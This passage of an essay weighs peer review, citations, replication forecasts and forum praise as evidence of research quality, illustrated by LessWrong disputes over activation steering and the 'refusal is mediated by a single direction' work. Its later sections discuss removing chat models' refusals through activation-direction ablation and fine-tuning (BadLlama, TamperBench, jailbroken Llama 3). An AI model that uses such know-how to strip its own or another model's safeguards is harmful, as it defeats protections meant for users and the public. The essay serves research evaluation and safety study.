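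They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be slightly unfair, since the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation with citations is harder to detect when the scores hardly vary. Citations are also a doubtful standard for judging reviewers.

These results come from machine learning, so they probably apply to interpretability papers better than the other evidence in this section does. But both experiments took place before researchers could easily use language models to write papers and reviews. If three reviewers ask the same model for an assessment, they may all repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would then be little better evidence than a single review.

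### Whether reliable findings get more citations

Citations accumulate over years, which gives other researchers time to discover that a result is wrong, so one might expect citations to be better evidence than early praise. The best-known test of this comes from the social sciences, where several large projects have repeated published experiments with new participants to see whether the original effect reappears.

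*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of papers tested in three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 80 papers in the main analysis, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap didn't close after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure to replicate.

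Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's explanation is that editors and reviewers hold surprising results to a lower standard. If a paper can get into *Science* by being either very solid or very interesting, the interesting papers that get in will be less solid on average, even if the two qualities are unrelated in research as a whole. They acknowledge that their data can't confirm this explanation, because it includes no rejected papers. Something similar could happen with AI techniques, because people mostly hear about the ones that passed some filter.

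The finding became famous partly through a mistake in the press release, which said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more" when it should have said 153 more times. Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed this out in a blog post and said he would rather see a ratio, such as 1.5 or 2 times as many. He also agreed with Carol Ting's more serious complaint that the analysis sorts papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single replication reached statistical significance. A good finding can miss that threshold by bad luck. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure without a threshold, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original. The association was in the same direction but only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

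Readers of Gelman's post also suggested that the replicators might have picked famous papers that looked likely to fail. This objection is weaker, because the three projects drew on all the experimental papers in certain journals and years.

The bigger problem is that the gap doesn't appear in every replication project. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, looked only at the psychology project and found no association between replication and citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy accept that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant, and their largest estimate is for *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers. The data suggest that, among papers in leading journals, a high citation count has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but they don't establish that a highly cited finding is less likely to be true.

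*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making, chosen partly for their influence. Half had more than about 1,000 citations. Sixteen of the 28 (57%) replicated, which is not much better than the rate of about half in broader samples.

Researchers disagree about whether citations fall once a finding has failed.

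- Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and estimated a fall of 5% to 9%, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication.
- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, had a larger sample of 228 failed findings and estimated a fall of 14%, which grew over time.
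- Ankel-Peters, Fiala and colleagues, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found that critical comments in a leading economics journal had no effect on citations of the papers they criticised, even when they identified substantive problems.

The two psychology estimates are compatible, and even a 14% fall is small. A paper that was getting 100 citations a year would still get 86 after someone showed that its main result didn't hold up.

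Belief in a paper may not be the main reason people cite it. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, scientists choose references largely for how well they support an argument. In machine learning, critics also have to cite the work they criticise, so each paper showing that SAEs lose to linear probes adds to the citation counts of the SAE papers it tests.

Citations may be more informative when researchers have to get something working before they can build on it. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among computer models of biological processes published between 2013 and 2020, those whose results other people could reproduce got about 30% more citations than the rest. An AI technique with published code is more like such a model than like a psychology experiment, since people who try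 to use it will soon find out if it doesn't run. But "reproducible" here means that the model gives the published results when someone else runs it, and an SAE could do that every time and still be worse than a linear probe.

### When researchers have to make a forecast

The best evidence for trusting other researchers' judgement comes from studies that asked them to predict which findings would replicate. In most of these studies, participants first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. They then traded contracts that paid out only if the finding replicated, so anyone who thought a price was wrong could make money by correcting it. If a contract that pays one token sells for 0.70, the price can be read as a 70% chance that the finding will replicate.

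In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such studies covering 103 findings in total. They counted a market as right if its final price was on the correct side of 0.50.

| Source of the findings | Number | Replicated | Rate expected by the market | Market was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% |
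| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% |

The surveys did slightly worse than the markets, with 66% right, and their correlation with the outcomes was almost the same (0.56, compared with 0.58 for the markets). So most of the information was already in the participants' separate opinions, and trading added a little.

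The 73% is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Someone who knew only whether most findings in each project had replicated, and predicted that outcome for every finding in it, would have been right 60% of the time. In economics, the market did no better than someone who always predicted replication. But the forecasters didn't know the replication rates, and their overall result is still clearly better than guessing. If a market is right 73% of the time about good and bad findings alike, a favourable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which is moderate evidence even though it comes from a whole group of researchers with money at stake.

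Forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting 63% of the findings to replicate when 49% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues found the same bias with their 28 classic experiments, where the market expected 70% to replicate and 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was weaker there, at 0.43, and the survey's correlation with outcomes was only 0.26, with an interval that includes zero.

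The largest recent test was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US military research agency DARPA. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. One team used surveys and markets and was right 73% of the time. The other had small groups discuss each paper before giving their estimates and was right 68% of the time. With only 37 replications, each figure has a standard error of more than 7 percentage points, so the results fit the earlier studies but don't show which method is better.

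The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the same programme tested three automated methods of predicting replication, and none worked consistently. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what current language models could do. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared replication with many other signs of credibility. Replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with human and machine predictions, and measures of repeatability had a median correlation of 0.08 with the other indicators.

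Expertise seems to make little difference to how well people predict whether a finding will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and experienced judges both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them. Much of the skill may lie in noticing warning signs that anyone can learn to spot, such as a p-value just under 0.05. Forecasting is harder without such clues. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports little evidence that 39 forecasters could predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses, for which there were no earlier results to examine.

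Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers with lower prediction market prices, meaning that experts doubted them more, had more citations. These experts weren't necessarily the people citing the papers, but some people in the field had doubts that citation counts didn't reveal. The experts had to predict whether a result would hold up, while people who cite or praise a paper are usually judging something else, such as whether it is interesting.

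These forecasts all concern the social sciences, and the findings may not transfer well to AI. A replication tests whether an effect exists. The effects reported for steering vectors and SAEs often do exist, and the dispute is over whether a simpler method would have done better. To predict that, forecasters would need to know how well the baseline was tuned, which papers don't always report. But many people who comment on a new technique have trained probes and SAEs themselves, so they may have better private information than a psychologist reading about an unfamiliar experiment.

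To get a useful opinion about a new detector, someone could ask ten researchers, separately and before any discussion, for the probability that it will beat a tuned linear probe on a dataset its inventors haven't seen. Those ten estimates would be more informative than a hundred upvotes, and someone could later check them. Chandrashekar and colleagues say that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one. This applies even more strongly to AI techniques, because the test may take a few days of computing instead of months of recruiting participants. Forecasts are most useful for deciding which techniques to test first.

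## Two disputes over praise and use by red-teamers

In 2023 and 2024, people on LessWrong argued about two new techniques that nobody had yet compared properly with the alternatives. In each argument, someone cited other people's reactions as evidence. Many of those involved were researchers who knew the field well, so the threads are a fair test of how much such evidence can show.

### Praise for steering GPT-2-XL

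The 2023 argument began with a post by Alex Turner and several co-authors about a cheap way to make steering vectors. They computed each vector from just two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used it to steer GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, while it continued some other text. Normally the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with this vector it wrote a declaration of love. Another vector made it bring up weddings. The method needed no training and no labelled data. The authors also reported failures, including about an hour spent looking for a vector that would make the model speak French. (A reader later found one that worked.)

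Thomas Kwa commented that this was "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and that it had lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by around 1%. A moderator featured the post on the site but said they were very uncertain how useful the idea would be.

When someone asked Kwa which achievements he was ranking below this one, he gave a more modest answer than his headline. He wanted researchers to have a toolbox for making AI systems behave in chosen ways, and he thought this work could give them finer control over a model's internals than anything else he had seen. He didn't necessarily mean it was the largest advance over the state of the art. He also doubted that adding a "be nice" vector to a very powerful system would make it safe. On 25 May he added that training on human feedback was more impressive for what it let people get systems to do, though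 he kept the post in his all-time top ten.

Kwa was mostly praising a research direction. Someone who read only his first sentence could easily have thought he meant the technique worked better than competing techniques, but he hadn't said that and nobody had tested it.

### The complaint about earlier work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and comments as Dan H, asked for a more thorough account of related work. He had been looking for a discussion of task vectors, which Ilharco, Schmidt and colleagues had described in December 2022. To make one, researchers fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

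τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original).

Adding a multiple of the task vector τ to the original weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. For example, researchers can make a model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. Turner's team did similar arithmetic on activations.

Hendrycks at first thought the post cited only two related works, because a formatting break made the related-work section look shorter than it was. It cited 14, as the authors later pointed out, and a moderator defended the section as adequate. But the post's comparison with task vectors was one sentence in a footnote. Hendrycks argued that if the two ideas were similar, researchers outside the community had months earlier published something close to what Kwa, a careful reader, now called the most impressive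 achievement in alignment. He asked what that implied about the forum's ability to notice progress that people hadn't posted there.

Another critic went further and told readers to worry that Hendrycks was the only person raising the point. According to this critic, others with the expertise to raise it had given up on commenting. The critic saw all the work in this area as variations on one idea: researchers find a direction, by learning it or by averaging, and use it to change a model's activations or weights. Averaging, in this view, is more or less one step of learning. That is easy to check for a logistic regression probe. If it starts with all its weights at zero and sees equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step of gradient descent changes the weights by

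η(μ₊ − μ₋)/4,

where η is the step size and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. This is the difference of averages multiplied by a constant.

That is a good argument about novelty, but closely related methods can still perform very differently. On *AxBench*, a trained vector later steered more than twice as well as a difference of averages. The similarity was therefore not evidence that the new method was better or worse than task vectors.

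### What the authors said was new

Turner's team replied that they had never claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations, and that they had cited two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that had already done it. They claimed to be the first to do it without an optimiser to find the vectors, which let them try out ideas much faster. Their method also differs from task vectors in that it only requires running the model on a few prompts, while task vectors require fine-tuning. The team expanded their discussion of task vectors and added subheadings to the section on earlier work.

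Turner said he found task vectors exciting too. He was very unsure how much his own technique could do, and thought it might do anything from superficially changing a model's style to switching its priorities on and off.

A commenter who supported the post argued that the new vectors were orders of magnitude more efficient because they needed so little data and computing. Hendrycks accepted this and asked whether performance suffered as a result. Someone else agreed that a reviewer could reasonably request a direct comparison, for instance on reducing toxicity, and wanted to see one too.

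By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The authors had a real but narrow claim to novelty, and the critics fairly objected to the phrase "a new way of interacting with LLMs", which readers could take to mean that nobody had explored anything like it.

### Whether the praise showed ignorance

Praise like Kwa's is likely if a technique is a real advance, but also if the idea is just new to the reader, so Hendrycks was right not to accept it as evidence of an advance. But his own inference has a similar weakness, because someone who knew the earlier work might also have praised the post.

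One way to separate the two explanations is to tell readers about the earlier work and see whether they still praise the post as highly. Kwa mostly did. After a brief look at the task-vector paper, he said he was very impressed by it too, but still leaned towards activations, with fairly high uncertainty. He is only one reader, and people don't like to retract praise in public. But other commenters knew at least part of the literature, since several pointed to related work on word embeddings, image generators and the internal layers of language models. So the strong criticism, that the forum's readers were unaware of such research, is overstated. Hendrycks's milder point, that most readers would not have learned from the post how crowded the area already was, is better supported.

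### How long the measurement took

Turner's team later wrote up the work as a full paper, "adding a few systematic tests", according to the announcement *actadd steering language models without optimization*. A follow-up study by Turner and others tried to answer the question about performance. They made a steering vector for sycophancy in two Llama 2 models, using multiple-choice questions with a flattering and an honest answer. They compared it with fine-tuning on the same questions and with putting examples in the prompt. According to the announcement, steering outperformed both.

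In the comment thread, readers found problems with the baselines. The prompt meant to reduce sycophancy seemed to increase it, and one of the researchers agreed that the criticism was fair and that nobody had optimised the prompts. Fine-tuning and steering had also each reduced sycophancy to about zero on the open-ended test, so it couldn't show whether using both would reduce sycophancy further, as Turner had predicted it would. A harder test could have shown this, and Turner offered to run one.

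In January 2025, *AxBench* reported that there was still no benchmark for comparing such methods directly. Its results favoured prompting and fine-tuning, but it didn't test task vectors, so it too fell short of what Hendrycks had asked for. Cooper Stickland and colleagues partly answered Hendrycks's question about drawbacks. They found that steering made answers to complex questions worse, and in some cases the drop was as large as the one expected from halving the computing power used to train the model.

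Kwa's comment has held up better as a bet on the research direction than as a claim about performance. Steering proved useful in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The refusal post and its sceptic

The other dispute was about a post from 27 April 2024 that reached a score of 257. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that whether a chat model refuses a request depends on a single direction in its activations. Neel Nanda had supervised the project as part of a training programme. The team had used the finding to build a jailbreak for models with public weights.

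A co-author said in the comments that the project was mainly interpretability research. The team wanted to know whether an insight into a model's internals could be useful on a real task, because that would be evidence that the insight was right. The co-author tentatively thought the team had succeeded, though less than they would have liked.

A sceptic disagreed. Removing refusals was a real task, but the sceptic saw no useful improvement over existing methods, and the post included no well-tuned baselines for comparison. Without such an improvement, the sceptic argued, the result did not make it less likely that the team's techniques were "fake" and its picture of models wrong.

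Rohin Shah thought this was too harsh. In some other work, he said, researchers look for anything interpretable and find, for example, a feature for Arabic text. This team had chosen from a fairly small set of practically important problems and then found something interesting. That should count against the suspicion that interpretability researchers succeed only by looking where success is easy. The sceptic hadn't understood the argument that way before, and agreed that it made the results slightly better.

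Choosing refusal as the topic in advance reduced the chance of a lucky find from a wide search, but the team could still search among possible results within that topic. Nanda later recalled that the project began as an attempt to find the circuit behind refusal, and that the single direction was Andy Arditi's fallback idea, based on partial results.

### The test they discussed

The same author argued that removing a model's safeguards with fewer computing resources than fine-tuning was a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but wanted more benchmarking before claiming the saving too confidently. The sceptic doubted that anyone would choose this method if they started from the problem, tuned a fine-tuning set-up carefully and picked whatever worked best. The author conceded that the post hadn't really addressed that, but said the method might still win where memory or computing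 power was scarce, and that a novel technique slightly worse than fine-tuning would be a partial victory.

Somebody else asked the sceptic for evidence that fine-tuning was better, since fine-tuning can be slow and expensive. The question was reasonable, but the burden of proof was on the team, because it had the method and the models at hand and wanted others to believe it had made an advance.

The author then asked whether the team's jailbreak would count as a success on a real task if it matched or beat the state of the art on HarmBench, a public benchmark of attacks on language models. The sceptic was inclined to say yes if it did better than other jailbreaks under the same assumptions, but with somewhat less enthusiasm if it needed far more computing power. The sceptic also wanted the comparison to include the nearest simpler technique, and thought the team would probably succeed.

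"Under the same assumptions" is the important part of this answer because attackers have different levels of access. Someone with a copy of an open model can change its weights, while the user of a commercial chatbot can only write prompts. A method that changes the weights might beat every prompt-based attack and still be worse than fine-tuning, which requires the same access. The two also never quite settled whether matching the state of the art would be enough. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that a claim to the state of the art implies that a method is meaningfully better than the alternatives on most tasks, not just that its average score is higher. By that standard, a narrow lead on HarmBench would not have been enough either.

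### The argument from an absent yawn

In another branch of the discussion, the sceptic again doubted that these techniques improved on the state of the art. A commenter replied that somebody had since used the method on Llama 3, and people had reacted as if it were cool and quite effective. The commenter would have expected them to be unimpressed if better tools already existed, and concluded that the method was apparently letting people do new things, or do old things faster.

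The sceptic called this "a very reasonable criticism" and promised to think about it. That response was perhaps too generous, because the criticism supports a weaker conclusion than the one in dispute.

The enthusiasm is evidence against the method being worse than familiar tools in every way. It would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had been stronger, cheaper, easier and just as interesting. But people can be enthusiastic about a method that is better in only one of these ways. They may have liked this one because it was quick, because they hadn't seen it before, or because a single direction is a surprisingly simple explanation for something as complicated as refusal. If informed readers would react warmly to 80% of methods that beat the state of the art and to 60% of methods that are merely new and easy, a warm reaction favors the first kind over the second by a likelihood ratio of only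 about 1.3.

People who are unimpressed by a method are also hard to see, because they seldom comment. Suppose 1,000 people who know how to fine-tune a model hear about the method, and 900 of them are unimpressed. If one in five of the impressed people comments and one in a hundred of the unimpressed people does, the thread will contain 20 enthusiastic comments and nine dismissive ones. More than two thirds of the comments will be positive, even though 90% of the people who heard about the method were unimpressed.

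Some comments were more informative than general praise. One reader measured how well a modified copy of Llama 3 predicted ordinary text, and got a perplexity of 9.22, compared with 9.75 for the original (lower is better). It would be surprising if the modification had improved the model. The reader suspected that the original scored worse because it had been compressed more heavily, and another commenter advised comparing copies at the same level of compression. The test doesn't settle much, but unlike a comment such as "oh cool", it has visible faults and anyone could repeat it properly.

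### A red-teamer who could have fine-tuned

One author then added, as further evidence, that the method had passed what the author called the Twitter test for at least one user. More importantly, a red-teamer had used it to stop the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from refusing requests, in order to create data for a study. The red-teamer clearly knew how to fine-tune, having co-authored BadLlama, an earlier project that had removed a Llama model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The author admitted that Arditi had helped.

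This is better evidence than the missing yawn. The red-teamer had a job to do and had used the main alternative, so they can't have chosen something else out of ignorance.

Even so, the choice shows only that the method was good enough for this job, given the effort it required. Suppose a study needs 1,000 answers. Fine-tuning takes a day to set up and produces a model that answers 98% of requests, while the new method takes an hour and produces one that answers 90%. The researcher would need about 1,020 requests with the fine-tuned model and about 1,110 with the other. Running the extra 90 requests takes almost no effort, so it would be sensible to use the weaker method and save most of a day.

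Arditi's help makes it harder to judge how much effort the method takes. An inventor can choose good settings, fix errors and recognise a bad result, so a user with that help has less work to do than a stranger would. The help may also be why the red-teamer tried the method. To separate these effects, one could ask whether the same person later used the method without help, or whether people who had never spoken to its inventors chose it over fine-tuning. The comment didn't address either question, and its writer had a stake in the answer and would have been less likely to hear about red-teamers who tried the method and gave up.

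### Credit for an older idea

The refusal post set off another argument about earlier work. Hendrycks passed on a complaint from Andy Zou, a co-author of a 2023 paper on representation engineering, that a section of that paper already showed "exactly this". The post's authors replied that the section was about making a model refuse more reliably and covered only one model. A demonstration in the paper's code did remove a refusal, but only for one prompt on one model, and they hadn't known about it. They agreed that they should have cited the paper and added a section on related work, but they still disputed that the results were the same.

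A follow-up comment from Hendrycks and Zou, which called the missing citation highly unusual and raised the possibility of misconduct, quickly fell to a score of −18. That score is hard to interpret. The request for a citation was right, as the authors accepted, but the claim that the work was a duplicate was much more doubtful, and the accusation probably annoyed people. A researcher who had published an early attempt at the same task downvoted the comment and listed several ways in which the new work went further, but agreed that a formal paper should discuss the earlier one. This reply is far more useful than the score because it separates the question of citation from the question of duplication.

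Nanda later wrote that he often met people who wrongly believed that the refusal paper had introduced steering vectors. At the time, he had considered it standard wisdom that a model represents most concepts as single directions, and he hadn't thought the paper was a big deal. Many readers were apparently meeting the idea for the first time, so some of their enthusiasm was for older work. Hendrycks had suspected something similar in 2023.

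### What later evidence settled

The published version, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), reports the effect in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the original result is very unlikely to have been an accident of one model. The paper describes the jailbreak as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, with minimal effect on the model's other abilities. That is an advance of a kind, but a simpler and more efficient method doesn't necessarily remove refusals more completely.

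Nanda's later account supports the convenience explanation. By then, the paper had more than 400 citations. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face were labeled as using an adaptation of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. Nanda had expected little demand because people could already fine-tune away a model's safeguards cheaply, but he wrote that he had been wrong. He guessed that people chose the technique because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it.

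Arditi can't have helped with more than a few of those 5,000 models, so his help doesn't explain most of them. But they aren't 5,000 separate comparisons with fine-tuning, because many of their makers probably used the same few tools, and some may never have tried anything else.

More systematic work on attacks points towards fine-tuning as the stronger option. TamperBench, a benchmark listed in the research organisation FAR.AI's *All Publications*, tests 21 models against nine types of attack and tries a range of settings for each, as a fair comparison requires. The most severe attack was generally a form of fine-tuning, which fits the sceptic's guess about what people would choose if they cared only about strength. However, TamperBench doesn't directly compare fine-tuning with the method from the refusal post, and it doesn't rank attacks by the effort they take, which seems to be what most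 users cared about.

Researchers have also qualified the scientific claim. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a small reproduction from 2026, found that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but warns against concluding that the model stores refusal along only one. It cites Joad and colleagues, who found several distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused. The method could work for red-teamers whether there was one such direction or several, so their success with it doesn't show which is the case.

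None of this uptake shows that the technique made anyone safer. Most people who download a model without refusals are presumably not trying to improve its safeguards. The finding could still help defenders by showing how brittle those safeguards are, and Nanda mentions a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. He hoped the work would make people more aware of the problem and thought it probably had, but he didn't know whether this had changed anything. He also thought jailbroken open models would have been available anyway. Evidence of a safety benefit would have to come from defenders, for example a safeguard that withstands attacks better because its designers understood this weakness.
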